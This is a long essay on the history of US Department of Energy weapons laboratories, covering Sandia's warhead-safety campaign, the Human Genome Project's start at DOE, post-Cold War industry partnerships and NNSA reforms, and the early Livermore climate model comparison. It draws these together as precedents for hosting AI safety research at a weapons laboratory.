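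Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, reviewed the weapons already in service and concluded that the older ones needed refitting or retirement. His superiors backed him. In 1974 he and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, briefed the commission, and Fowler wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, the commission's head of military applications, about the safety of the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints the letter among the background documents for that later bomb.

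The new features went into new weapons fairly soon. The first bombs with the safer electrical system entered the stockpile in 1976, and the first that also had the safer explosive followed in 1979. Older weapons took longer, because the armed services had to give them up for refitting or do without them. Between 1975 and 1990, Sandia staff showed a burned circuit board to more than 5,000 people in briefings. In September 1980, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and a missile with a warhead on top exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. Neither these accidents nor any earlier one caused a nuclear explosion, which made further delay easier to defend.

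Sandia promoted Peurifoy to vice president in 1983. A panel reviewing weapon safety reported in 1988, and the following year Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn, who took the matter to the Secretary of Energy. The Washington Post reported the safety problems in 1990. That year, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, the government took the SRAM-A short-range attack missile off its alert bombers, and the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists for an independent review. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1990), Drell, Foster and Townes described the withdrawal as a temporary step to reduce the risk of accidents that could spread plutonium or even produce a nuclear explosion.

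The government disputed a separate concern about the W-88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported in May that experts had concluded an accident while loading the missiles could devastate nearby towns. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, answered that the W-88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current standards. An Energy Department official testified that weapons safety had high priority. By 1995 even the Los Alamos Study Group, a critical group, considered the weapons of the planned stockpile fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion (*Nuclear Weapons Safety*). It attributed most of the improvement to the retirement of older weapons, many of which left service as the Cold War ended. Peurifoy got the result he wanted, but it is hard to tell how much of it he caused.

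### How the cases compare

The four tests from the hypothetical Livermore team separate these cases fairly well. The table omits the miners because a different agency did most of the research on them.

| Case | Who set the questions | Money and staff | Publication | Unwelcome findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Wartime project's doctors | No known cut | Commission withheld reports for fear of lawsuits | Main report unavailable until 1971 |
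| Radiation risk, Livermore | Gofman and Tamplin | Nearly all lost, by their account | Published, reportedly against pressure | Commission rejected them; Academy partly agreed |
| Reactor cooling, Oak Ridge | Commission, through Shaw's division | Shaw controlled the budget | Researchers' doubts came out at public hearings | Rules tightened; Weinberg lost his post |
| Warhead safety, Sandia | Sandia's engineers | Kept for two decades | Mostly inside government until 1990 | New weapons changed quickly; old ones stayed on alert |

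In these cases, the commission usually withheld a finding, stopped paying for the work or left it unused. None is a clear case of bending in the strict sense, since neither Gofman's group nor Oak Ridge's accident researchers switched to weapons work. For someone deciding where to put AI safety research, these responses may matter as much as bending does, and a rule against changing a project's purpose would not have prevented them.

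Sandia has the best record of these laboratories, but a laboratory probably finds it easier to tolerate a critic who recommends more engineering than one who recommends stopping. Fixing the problems Peurifoy found required new switches, refits and redesigned bombs, and Sandia's engineers would do much of that work. By one estimate given to Congress in 1991, bringing the remaining weapons up to modern standards would have taken 10 to 20 nuclear explosive tests, which would also have provided work for the weapons laboratories. Gofman's findings pointed towards tighter radiation limits and perhaps fewer reactors, and nobody at Livermore stood to gain from either.

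Self-interest doesn't explain Peurifoy's own conduct. He also pressed for warheads to be retired, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico remembers him as a strong critic of costly programmes to extend the life of warheads, which would have brought Sandia more money. Self-interest may help to explain why his managers promoted him. Rank is a weaker explanation, because Weinberg's higher rank did not protect him.

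The government may also have tolerated Sandia's dissent partly because the public could not hear it, though with only one case on each side this is a guess. Peurifoy argued with generals and officials for some 15 years before the dispute reached the newspapers, while Gofman and Tamplin took theirs to a public meeting at once. An AI safety team that valued publication would have to give up the protection that secrecy may have given Peurifoy.

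The commission and its successors seldom changed course until people outside the programme forced them to. Critics at a public hearing did so for reactors, and a senator, a newspaper and a panel appointed by Congress did so for warheads. The National Academy took about three years to find merit in Gofman and Tamplin's case for a lower radiation limit. The plutonium given to patients was not publicly investigated until the 1990s, by which time most of the patients had died.

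## The Human Genome Project's start in the Department of Energy, 1984 to 2003

The Department of Energy was the first to propose the Human Genome Project to Congress, and by 2003 the project had sequenced nearly all human DNA. Los Alamos and Livermore made some of its early maps, and the results went into public databases. The project is an encouraging precedent for people who want a weapons laboratory to host public research, so it matters why the work stayed open.

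### Bomb survivors and inherited mutations

The department became involved in genetics because radiation can alter the human genome, a sequence of about three billion chemical units called base pairs. If the change, or mutation, occurs in an egg or sperm cell, a child can inherit it. Just after the war, the Atomic Energy Commission spent far more on genetics than any other agency, according to *The Gene Wars*, a history by Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who followed the genome project for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

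From 1947 the commission paid for a long study of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some leading geneticists expected terrible results. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations, suggested that survivors might have preferred death if they could have foreseen the effects a thousand years later. But after three decades researchers had found no significant increase in cancer, birth defects or genetic disease among the survivors' children. Any inherited damage was too slight for existing methods to detect. Lindee (2016) argues that worry about radiation did much to shape human genetics after 1945.

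In December 1984 the department co-sponsored a meeting at Alta, Utah, on whether new ways of analysing DNA could detect extra mutations in the children of atomic-bomb survivors. *The Alta Summit, December 1984* (Cook-Deegan, 1989) lists 19 participants, including veterans of the survivor studies and young molecular biologists who had never met them. The expected effect was small. An ordinary child has roughly 30 new mutations, or one in every hundred million base pairs. The parents of the 12,000 or so children in the study had received an average dose of 43 rads, which should have raised that rate by about 30%.

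Researchers would have had to examine 45 billion base pairs of the children's DNA, and four to five times as much of the parents', to detect a 30% rise. The children's DNA would contain about 450 new mutations at the ordinary rate, and radiation would add about 135. Biologists were then sequencing some two million base pairs a year, so the children's DNA alone would have taken them more than 22,000 years. The participants concluded that no available method could detect such a rise without an enormous programme. But they had spent five days comparing methods for handling DNA on a much larger scale, and several of these methods later became part of the genome project.

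### DeLisi's proposal

Charles DeLisi, who had used computers to study DNA sequences at the National Cancer Institute, took over the department's Office of Health and Environmental Research in 1985. That October he read a draft report from the Office of Technology Assessment on detecting mutations, which drew on the Alta meeting, and thought of a project to sequence the entire human genome. The U.S. Department of Energy says the scientific reason for the project was that a complete reference sequence seemed the best basis for studying what radiation and energy by-products do to genes.

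DeLisi and his colleague David Smith asked the biologists at Los Alamos for comments. Just before Christmas, they received an enthusiastic five-page memo that proposed the project as a means of international cooperation. Its main author, Mark Bitensky, hoped the national laboratories would become "the ultimate advocates for the understanding of human life." Smith predicted that critics would call the work technical drudgery and say that small groups choosing their own problems would be more efficient. DeLisi replied that biologists would do the drudgery anyway, and that the choice was whether to spread it over thirty years or ten.

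In March 1986 Los Alamos held a workshop in Santa Fe, where scientists agreed that sequencing the genome was feasible but did not agree on how to organise the work. DeLisi then proposed two phases. The first would map the chromosomes, the 24 distinct packages of DNA in human cells, while engineers developed faster sequencing machines and better software. The second would sequence the mapped DNA if the first went well. He started work in fiscal 1987 by moving money from other parts of his budget. Cook-Deegan puts the amount at $4.5 million in one written account and $5.5 million in the other.

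The department took scientific advice on the plan rather late. According to Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project*, DeLisi's office and the White House budget office agreed on a multiyear budget in December 1986, but the outside scientists reviewing the plan did not discuss costs until February 1987. Their report recommended $200 million a year, with the department in charge. At least seven of the 14 reviewers had private reservations about giving the department that much control. They accepted the wording because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, seemed unwilling to act.

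### A programme for unemployed bomb designers

David Botstein, a geneticist who had been at Alta, called the plan "DOE's program for unemployed bomb-makers." The department answered that its laboratories had some of the world's best supercomputers and long experience running projects that combined physicists, engineers and biologists. The laboratories could also sort chromosomes. A machine passes dyed chromosomes one at a time through a laser beam, identifies each by how brightly it glows, and diverts the wanted ones into a separate tube. This lets biologists study one chromosome separately from the other 23.

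Leroy Hood, a pioneer of automated sequencing who testified in favour of the project, objected to this answer. He said the equipment was irrelevant unless the laboratories also had people who understood the biology well enough to use it. His criticism was more useful than Botstein's because the department could act on it. In 1987 the department set out to recruit Charles Cantor, a leading developer of methods for separating large pieces of DNA, to run a new genome centre at its Berkeley laboratory.

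Botstein was largely right about the motive. Cook-Deegan concludes that mutation research was too narrow a basis for such a large programme, and that finding a new purpose for the laboratories soon became a stronger one. In May 1987, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home to both Los Alamos and Sandia, asked a meeting of laboratory directors and others, "What happens if peace breaks out?" The genome was one of several answers, and Domenici became the department's strongest supporter in the Senate. But a laboratory that wants new work for its staff can still do the work well. Here the laboratories' self-interest pushed them towards civilian biology, the opposite of the shift towards national-security missions that worries people about AI safety research.

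The plan began with the question of whether the bomb had damaged the survivors' children, but it left that question behind. Five years after Alta there was a national genome programme but still no sensitive test for inherited mutations. Technical difficulty is enough to explain this, since the scientists at Alta had said the test was out of reach, and nobody seems to have dropped the question to protect the department. Even so, the project moved from a question whose answer might have embarrassed a nuclear agency to a subject much less awkward for its sponsor.

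### How the health institutes came to lead

Many biologists first discussed the plan at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1986. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate who strongly favoured sequencing, estimated the cost at $1 per base pair, or about $3 billion. According to *Early Skirmishes*, another chapter of Cook-Deegan's book, the figure caused an uproar among younger scientists who feared for their grants. Botstein warned them against letting one giant project decide what was important in biology, and they applauded. Smith defended the department's plan but conceded that perhaps the department should not lead it.

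The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, appointed a committee that included Botstein and other sceptics. Gilbert resigned from it to start a sequencing company, and Maynard Olson, who had been mapping the DNA of yeast, took his place. Olson helped the committee agree. In February 1988, its report recommended $200 million a year for a broader project than DeLisi's first idea. Biologists would first map the genome and improve their methods, and would study simpler organisms as well as humans. They would start large-scale sequencing once it was cheaper.

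The maps would be useful even if nobody finished the sequence, which made the project easier for other biologists to support. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* later called the early objections "seriously misguided", which seems unfair. The objectors were wrong that the project would ruin biology, but they helped revise it into the version that succeeded.

The committee wanted a single lead agency but did not name one. James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, had been shocked to hear of the energy department's plan in 1986 and compared it to the Bureau of Standards building a bomber. He told Congress that NIH outspent the department by a hundred to one in the relevant fields. But some of his officials argued that ordinary grants already covered the work, and he waited for scientists to agree among themselves before claiming the lead for NIH.

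Meanwhile, Domenici had proposed a law that would have put the Secretary of Energy in charge. Biologists telephoned Senate offices to protest, and a biotechnology trade association's survey found that its members wanted the project only if NIH ran it. Congress gave NIH its first dedicated genome money, $17.2 million, in December 1987. Wyngaarden, who now had the Research Council's report, told a House committee in spring 1988 that NIH was the right agency to lead. In October 1988 he appointed James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, to run NIH's genome office.

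Congress never formally named a lead agency. The two agencies signed an agreement that autumn to avoid a law that would have dictated how they worked together, and they published a joint five-year plan in 1990. NIH led because it had more money and most of the country's geneticists already depended on its grants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* lists genome spending by both agencies. The shares below, calculated from it, show how the balance changed.

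| Fiscal year | Department of Energy | NIH | Energy department's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $10.7 million | $17.2 million | 38% |
| 1991 | $47.4 million | $87.4 million | 35% |
| 1995 | $68.7 million | $153.8 million | 31% |
| 1999 | $89.9 million | $225.7 million | 28% |
| 2003 | $64.2 million | $372.8 million | 15% |
| Total, 1988 to 2003 | $1.02 billion | $2.79 billion | 27% |

The department's share fell mainly because NIH's spending grew faster. The department's own spending rose in most years and peaked at $90.1 million in 2002. The project is weak evidence of what happens when money is short, because the laboratories never had to choose between genome mapping and weapons work.

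### Maps, libraries and a database

Los Alamos and Livermore began by making libraries of single chromosomes. Biologists used a sorting machine to separate out many copies of one chromosome, cut the DNA into pieces and put each piece into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Any laboratory with a copy of the library could then study that chromosome without a sorting machine of its own.

The next job was to put the overlapping pieces of DNA in a library in order. The usual methods could copy pieces of about 40,000 base pairs. Chromosome 19, which Livermore chose to map, has around 60 million, so covering it would take about 1,500 pieces even without overlaps. Biologists compared the pieces to find those that shared a stretch of DNA, joined these into longer runs, and tried to close the gaps. Elbert Branscomb, one of the Alta participants, built the computer models for Livermore's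 map. Los Alamos mapped chromosome 16 in a similar way.

GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, also started at Los Alamos. NIH began supporting it there in 1982, when a physics laboratory was one of the few places with both large computers and an interest in biological data. By 1986 an NIH panel was asking for more money to keep up with the flow of sequences. Congress then funded a new centre for biological information at NIH's National Library of Medicine, and GenBank moved there in 1992. The weapons laboratory lost the most widely used resource it had created for biology, but the move did not harm biologists. NIH could take over the database without negotiating its release from a weapons programme because it had already been paying for it.

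The laboratories' weapons status caused mostly administrative trouble. Cook-Deegan explains that Livermore and Los Alamos answered mainly to the national-security side of the department, so its research office found them harder to direct. Separate contracts also complicated patents and staff exchanges. In 1987 officials chose Berkeley, which did no weapons work, as a genome centre before it had an approved proposal, and gave it a first-year budget of about $3 million. They judged this easier than solving the bureaucratic problems at Livermore, which kept its chromosome 19 project but had to wait several years to become a centre. Los Alamos had the same problems but was expected from the beginning to become a centre. Domenici's seat on the committees that set the department's budget no doubt helped.

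### Daily release and a new building

The U.S. Department of Energy records that it and the National Institutes of Health announced joint guidelines on sharing data in 1992. These generally allowed scientists six months before they had to release their results. That was reasonable for a small group preparing a paper, but it was a long delay once a few large centres were producing sequence for everyone.

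In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that was paying for much of the sequencing in England, brought the heads of the main sequencing centres together in Bermuda. John Sulston, who ran the trust's sequencing centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis pressed for immediate release of sequence data. They had already shared data freely while mapping and sequencing the genome of a small worm, and they did not want any company or laboratory to gain private control of the human sequence. The attendees agreed that centres would put assembled stretches of more than about 1,000 base pairs online, preferably within 24 hours, and send finished sequence to public databases at once.

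The Bermuda rules took away scientists' head start on publishing and left officials little time to delay the data. The rules suited DNA sequencing particularly well because others can use a sequence with little interpretation, and a reviewer can easily tell that it contains no weapons information. An AI safety team could release its test results daily under a similar rule, but its papers would need more judgement from the authors and any reviewer.

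In 1997 the Department of Energy combined the genome work of Livermore, Los Alamos and Berkeley in a new Joint Genome Institute. Two years later it opened a sequencing plant in Walnut Creek, between Berkeley and Livermore, and most of the work moved there. The institute later sequenced chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, including the two that the weapons laboratories had mapped. Sequencing had become factory work, done on rows of identical machines, and one site was cheaper to run than three. Staff and visitors at the new site also avoided the security checks at a weapons laboratory.

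### Why the work stayed open

The simplest explanation of the project's openness is that it had "no defense implications", which was one reason the British geneticist Walter Bodmer gave for recommending it at Cold Spring Harbor. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover human genes, and a better map of chromosome 19 could not help anyone build a warhead. So there was little to classify, even in 1986, when the department was acting alone and Los Alamos was already suggesting cooperation with the Soviet Union.

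But the Atomic Energy Commission had kept the plutonium injection reports secret because it feared lawsuits, even though they had no weapons value. The genome maps gave the department no reason to fear lawsuits either, because they didn't show that anyone was at fault. If the department had found a way to count mutations in survivors' children or in its own workers, the results might have been a harder test of its openness.

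NIH's funding probably affected how the project developed more than whether it was secret. NIH gave biologists an alternative to the energy department and set standards that the department then had to meet. In November 1989 Watson told a Senate hearing that NIH would spend part of its genome budget on the ethical and social effects of the research. Senator Al Gore interrupted the energy department's witness to ask whether the department had made the same commitment. The witness said no, and Gore strongly suggested that it should. Both agencies eventually set aside 3% to 5% of their genome budgets for this work.

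The Wellcome Trust had a similar effect in 1996. It was outside the US government, and a centre that withheld its data would have broken an agreement with partners abroad. The Bermuda rules cannot explain why the project was open in its first ten years, but they made data release much faster and harder to reverse. The Walnut Creek building is the weakest explanation for the project's openness, because Los Alamos and Livermore had shared their libraries and maps for years before it opened.

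The source of the laboratories' funding deserves more attention than it usually gets. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Program Management* places the genome programme in the Office of Energy Research, the forerunner of today's Office of Science. So even at Los Alamos and Livermore, the biologists worked for a civilian sponsor that wanted a reputation in biology, and secret results would not have helped it gain one. AI safety research sponsored by the NNSA would lack much of this protection against being drawn into national-security missions.

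One case is not enough to separate all these causes, which mostly worked in the same direction. AI safety researchers could copy some of the arrangements, such as a second funder, a rule for prompt release and a building outside the fence, but AI has military uses that genome mapping lacked.

When the sequence was nearly complete, the department began moving its biology back towards its own missions, though these were civilian ones. MIT Technology Review's *Sequence Sense* (2001) describes the department's next proposed programme, Genomes to Life, as a search for microbes and plants that could neutralise toxic waste or help produce clean energy.

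## New missions after the Cold War, 1989 to 2015

While biologists at Los Alamos and Livermore were mapping chromosomes, the weapons designers there had less and less work. The government stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and President Clinton continued the moratorium while he sought a permanent ban. In *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), a Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola reviewed what the laboratories should do next. The task force saw no threat that would justify a new warhead and no need to produce more of the old ones. Treaties with Moscow, if carried out, would shrink the US arsenal by 79% by 2003.

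The laboratories looked for other work. In 1989, Congress had made passing technology to American companies part of their mission. Spending on cleaning up old weapons sites had grown from $1.6 billion in 1989 to $6.2 billion in 1994, becoming the largest item in the department's $19 billion budget. The laboratories also pursued energy technology, climate modelling, fusion and ways to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The industrial partnerships are the easiest to follow, because auditors later collected ten years of figures on them.

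### Agreements with industry

Most of the partnerships were cooperative research and development agreements. Under these agreements, a company and a laboratory choose a project that interests both and fits the laboratory's mission, and scientists from each work on it. The company and laboratory agree beforehand who will own any inventions. The company may pay the laboratory but may not be paid by it. Starting in fiscal 1991, Congress set aside money for partnerships, so a laboratory could take one on without giving up any weapons research.

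The figures below are calculated from GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2002), a survey of 12 laboratories by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They cover only the three weapons laboratories, except for the set-aside money, which the laboratories shared with weapons factories. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which would make the fall after 1995 slightly steeper.

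| Fiscal year | Money set aside by Congress | Active agreements | New agreements | Department spending on agreements | Cash from partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $49 million | 105 | 82 | $16.4 million | $10.5 million |
| 1995 | $214 million | 576 | 200 | $193.6 million | $15.3 million |
| 1996 | $100 million | 570 | 111 | $158.8 million | $16.4 million |
| 1998 | $56 million | 358 | 87 | $62.2 million | $63.7 million |
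| 2001 | none | 298 | 53 | $21.5 million | $51.3 million |

Over the ten years, the department spent about $833 million on agreements at the three laboratories. Its spending per active agreement fell from about $336,000 in 1995 to $72,000 in 2001. Between 1996 and 2001, the number of active agreements fell by 72% at Livermore, 45% at Sandia and 30% at Los Alamos. The survey's text gives the combined drop as more than 60%, but its table gives 48%.

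Secrecy made the partnerships slow to set up. Officials told GAO in 1994 that the department controlled agreements tightly from Washington partly because of a tradition of keeping outsiders away from secret weapons technology. At four laboratories, a simple agreement with one company took an average of seven and a half months. By 2002 several managers thought the worst delays were over, and Los Alamos needed about three months from funding approval to signature. The decline continued as approvals got faster, so secrecy is a poor explanation for it.

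The decline began when Congress started to phase out the set-aside money in fiscal 1996 and ordered the department to close the office that promoted partnerships. At a hearing that August, subcommittee chairman Dana Rohrabacher pointed to a shrinking federal budget but said that many members and the laboratories wanted the partnerships to continue (House Committee on Science, 1996). Research managers were now supposed to pay for agreements out of their ordinary budgets if the work would significantly benefit their own programmes. At the weapons laboratories, those programmes were mainly stockpile maintenance and nonproliferation, and managers doubted that partnerships did much for either. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2001) found that the laboratories ended many agreements early or made the companies pay the whole cost. Sandia ended 18 in fiscal 2000 for lack of money.

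This change comes closer to a bend toward national-security missions than anything in the Atomic Energy Commission's record. Congress had funded the partnerships to help American businesses, but afterwards the department would pay only for those that served its own programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), the $14.5 million requested for defence technology programmes in fiscal 2001 was included in stockpile stewardship and had no budget line of its own. The change did not require anyone to classify a paper or overrule a scientist. It was still a change of degree, because agreements had always had to fit a laboratory's mission.

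Between 1996 and 2001, active agreements fell by 47% at the six open-science laboratories in the survey, all under the Office of Science, almost exactly as much as at the weapons laboratories. But the department's spending on agreements fell by only 12% at those six between 1995 and 2001, against 89% at the weapons laboratories. Much of the difference comes from Oak Ridge, where the department's energy efficiency programme, whose mission included working with industry, spent $26 million on agreements in 2001. At the other five, spending fell by 39%, still much less than at the weapons laboratories.

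Companies took over part of the cost of research at the weapons laboratories, as the last column of the table shows. They and other nonfederal customers also bought more research under contract. The number of contracts rose from 160 in 1995 to 749 in 2001, but the money they brought in rose only from $54 million to about $59 million. The contracts were also less useful to the laboratories as research, because the customer usually owned the inventions and its scientists seldom worked alongside the laboratory's.

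Some senators wanted the government's money restored. *Senate Report 107-30* backed legislation to fund national-security agreements adequately and to encourage clusters of technology companies around the laboratories. Congress already had a pilot programme for such clusters, but the NNSA told Congress in April 2002 that it had not carried out the pilot because of higher priorities, according to a GAO follow-up letter. The NNSA added that it supported partnerships that fulfilled mission requirements.

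### The Galvin report

Galvin's task force had argued against much of this in February 1995, when the partnerships were at their height. The task force found it ironic that the laboratories were "searching so hard for 'new missions'" when their existing missions gave them plenty of important work. It also thought the laboratories had more money than that work required, and that inventing missions was an unrealistic way to avoid shrinking.

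The task force opposed making industrial research a separate mission partly because of who would control it. Companies know their markets, so a laboratory that works for an industry has to let that industry choose and judge the projects, but a government laboratory spends public money and can't easily hand over those decisions. The task force also suspected that subsidies were attracting companies to projects that mattered little to them. The American Institute of Physics described the report as a response to complaints from the laboratory directors and as opposition to the Clinton administration's push for partnerships.

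The task force's short passage on "non-nuclear" work is the most important one for anyone who wants to put AI safety research at a weapons laboratory. The task force wrote that such work should continue as long as a paying customer requires it, but that it should also be rooted in nuclear weapons research, contribute to the laboratory's core research and pay its share of the overheads. The five interpretability researchers imagined at Livermore might find a customer, but they would have trouble showing that studying a commercial chatbot was rooted in weapons research. The easiest way to meet that requirement would be to study a model that weapons designers use.

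The task force still wanted directors to be free to use their discretionary money to start projects at the edge of a laboratory's mission. If a project outgrew that money and had little to do with the department's missions, the task force wanted the director to find another sponsor or move the work to the private sector. It also wanted outside experts to review all basic research at the laboratories except national-security work, and laboratory scientists to be free to travel and attend conferences.

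It also observed that defence research money had traditionally paid for much of the basic science at the weapons laboratories, and that this science was suffering as defence budgets fell. This suggests that civilian and weapons work, usually seen as rivals, do not always compete. A well-funded weapons programme can afford some open science, so long as its managers see a benefit in it.

The task force was harshest about management. Contractors formally ran the laboratories, but the task force thought Congress and the department had taken over so many decisions that the government was nearly running them itself. It collected some forty anecdotes of excessive oversight. Each laboratory had become a collection of hundreds of projects, each influenced by a different official in Washington. The task force proposed turning the laboratories into something like private non-profit corporations with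 the government as their customer, though members disagreed about whether to include the weapons laboratories. The department did not adopt this plan. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized the many studies of the laboratories for producing "a mountain of incompatible recommendations".

### Stockpile stewardship

By the time Galvin reported, the department had a replacement for the old mission. Between about 1993 and 1995 it set up science-based stockpile stewardship, a programme to keep ageing weapons safe and reliable without exploding any.

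Under the old system, designers could settle a serious doubt about a warhead by setting one off underground. Stewardship uses several methods instead. Technicians take weapons apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. Physicists run hydrodynamic tests, in which they detonate a weapon's chemical explosive around a metal stand-in for the nuclear material and X-ray it as it collapses. They also reanalyse records of past nuclear tests and use computers to calculate whether a change found in an old weapon would stop it from working. The task force ranked all of this below keeping skilled people, because somebody has to judge whether the calculations are right.

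Stewardship needed such large computers because simulating a weapon takes so many calculations. A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and works out how pressure, temperature and motion change in each cell from one instant to the next. Designers had been able to simplify this by assuming the weapon was symmetrical, but a weapon with a crack on one side needs a full three-dimensional model. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work increases about sixteenfold.

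The task force backed continued investment in advanced computing and recommended running the new research facilities as openly as security allowed. The stewardship program still pays for the big computers at the weapons laboratories, as shown by the simulation funding in Livermore's weapons account.

Stewardship also kept Livermore a weapons laboratory. Livermore had designed only four of the eleven weapon types then in service. The task force had proposed moving Livermore's direct stockpile work to the other two laboratories as conditions allowed, and its nuclear materials work within five years. Livermore would have kept enough design skill to check the other laboratories' work for some years and to help with nonproliferation and intelligence. But the task force noted that building the National Ignition Facility, a giant fusion laser, at Livermore would strengthen weapons design there.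 Livermore got the laser and remains a design laboratory.

### Wen Ho Lee and the founding of the NNSA

In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist whom investigators suspected of giving warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to China, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling defence information. By then Congress had used the defence authorisation law of October 1999 to create the NNSA and put the three weapons laboratories under it.

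The same law required citizens of countries on the government's "sensitive" list, including China, to undergo a background review before entering the laboratories. If one of the five imagined researchers were a Chinese citizen, she would need the review before starting work at Livermore, even on an unclassified project.

The new agency was supposed to give the weapons programme clearer management. It also gave the weapons laboratories a parent organisation devoted entirely to nuclear security. Civilian scientists at Livermore could still get money from the Office of Science, but the officials responsible for their laboratory now worked for a different part of the department, with its own budget and critics in Congress.

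### The reviews of 2014 and 2015

Congress created a panel in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2013 to examine how well the arrangement worked. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of an aerospace company, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. At a hearing in March 2014, Augustine said that the "experiment" of a semi-autonomous agency had failed (AIP, *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2014). He meant a failure of management. In their prepared statements to the Senate, the two chairmen stressed that the viability of the US nuclear deterrent was not in question (*Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, 2014).

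The panel's final report, that November, found the management of the nuclear programme "inefficient and ineffective" and made 19 recommendations. The National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* lists decision-making, the handling of risk and organisational culture among the problems it addressed. Congress had created the NNSA partly to fix a system that Galvin's task force considered broken, but the panel found many of the same problems two decades after the task force did. An outside research team would face the same slow decisions as everyone else at the laboratories.

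Some of the panel's remedies would have tied the department more closely to the military. Mies (2016) told a House hearing that joint budget and programme reviews would bring the department's plans into line with those of the Department of Defense. The panel also wanted the Senate Armed Services Committee to approve nominees for Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy. This was a reasonable way to get more attention for the weapons programme, but it would also have given a secretary another reason to favour that programme when civilian research competed with it for money.

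A separate commission reviewed all 17 of the department's laboratories in 2015. According to the National Academies, it called for fundamental changes, as the Augustine-Mies panel had, but the NNSA's plan of December 2016 offered mainly separate fixes. GAO reports that the commission also identified barriers to passing on the laboratories' technology, including the cost of collaborating with a laboratory and the immaturity of much of the technology. The cost barrier would also affect a university or foundation paying for AI safety research at a laboratory, since it would have to cover laboratory overheads as well as the research.

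### Why some of the new work lasted

The civilian missions of the 1990s may look like stopgaps that the laboratories dropped once weapons money returned. The money did return. The NNSA's budget was $16.7 billion in fiscal 2020, according to the National Academies, and the agency requested $19.8 billion for the following year. The laboratories' managers also did little to save the industrial partnerships with their own funds.

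The timing does not fit this explanation well. The partnerships grew fastest while the department was setting up stewardship, and they began to shrink when Congress cut the money set aside for them. Stewardship mattered later, because it gave managers a better use for the research money that might have replaced the lost funding.

A better predictor of which work survived is whether its sponsor had its own reasons to pay for it. The energy efficiency programme kept paying for industrial agreements because working with industry was part of its job. The department's civilian research office supported the genome work. Nonproliferation, which Galvin's task force already considered a major mission, has become a permanent part of the weapons laboratories' budgets. But the NNSA itself sponsors that work, and its experts draw on knowledge of how bombs work, so it is hardly evidence that civilian research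 can last there.

Help for small businesses is a more modest example. In 1995 Sandia had 393 agreements to give small companies technical assistance, and Los Alamos had 180. After the set-aside money ran out, New Mexico offered Sandia up to $1.8 million a year in tax relief for helping companies in the state, and Sandia still had 109 agreements in 2001. Los Alamos, which is also in New Mexico, had none after 1997.

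Having a civilian sponsor did not protect work that the sponsor regarded as a sideline. Reviewers approved 12 new projects for the Office of Science's own partnership fund. When Congress cut the fund from $10 million to $3 million in fiscal 2002, the office paid for five of them and told the partners in the other seven that there was no money that year. It then announced that it would close the fund. Some laboratory scientists had spent months persuading companies to take part, and the deputy director of the Berkeley laboratory said such experiences created "legends" about how hard it was to work with the department.

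## Climate model comparison at Lawrence Livermore, 1989 to 2026

The Department of Energy started a civilian programme at Livermore in 1989 to compare computer models of the climate. Its main sponsor has long been Biological and Environmental Research, the branch of the Office of Science that also paid for the department's genome work. The genome maps caused no political embarrassment, but the climate programme helped to show that people are warming the planet, and the White House now wants to stop "wasting" the branch's money on climate change. This makes the programme a close precedent for AI safety research that produces findings an administration dislikes.

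### How a model comparison works

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so modelers have to approximate them. Each group does this differently, which is partly why the models disagree about how much the world will warm. In a model intercomparison, many groups run the same experiment and submit their output in one format, so that analysts can trace the disagreement to particular parts of the models.

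Suppose three groups forecast warming of 2°C, 3°C and 5°C. They may have assumed different amounts of carbon dioxide, so nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from the models. An intercomparison would have all three groups double the carbon dioxide from the same starting level and run their models for the same number of years. If they now forecast warming of 2.6°C, 3.0°C and 4.4°C, nearly all the remaining difference must come from the models.

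Because the groups also submitted their cloud data in the same units, an analyst can see that low cloud shrinks by 1% in A and B but by 6% in C. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so losing them adds warming. The third group reruns model C with B's cloud rules, and its warming falls to 3.3°C. Clouds therefore explain 1.1 of the 1.4 degrees between B and C. Satellite records can then help show which model's clouds are more realistic.

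Scientists can also average the models they compare. If measured rainfall in a region is 3.0 millimetres a day and the three models give 2.6, 3.2 and 3.5, their average is 3.1, which is closer to the measurement than any single model's result. The Department of Energy's *PCMDI Fact Sheet* reports that the average of many models usually has smaller errors than the individual models. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the models share.

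### An open archive at a closed laboratory

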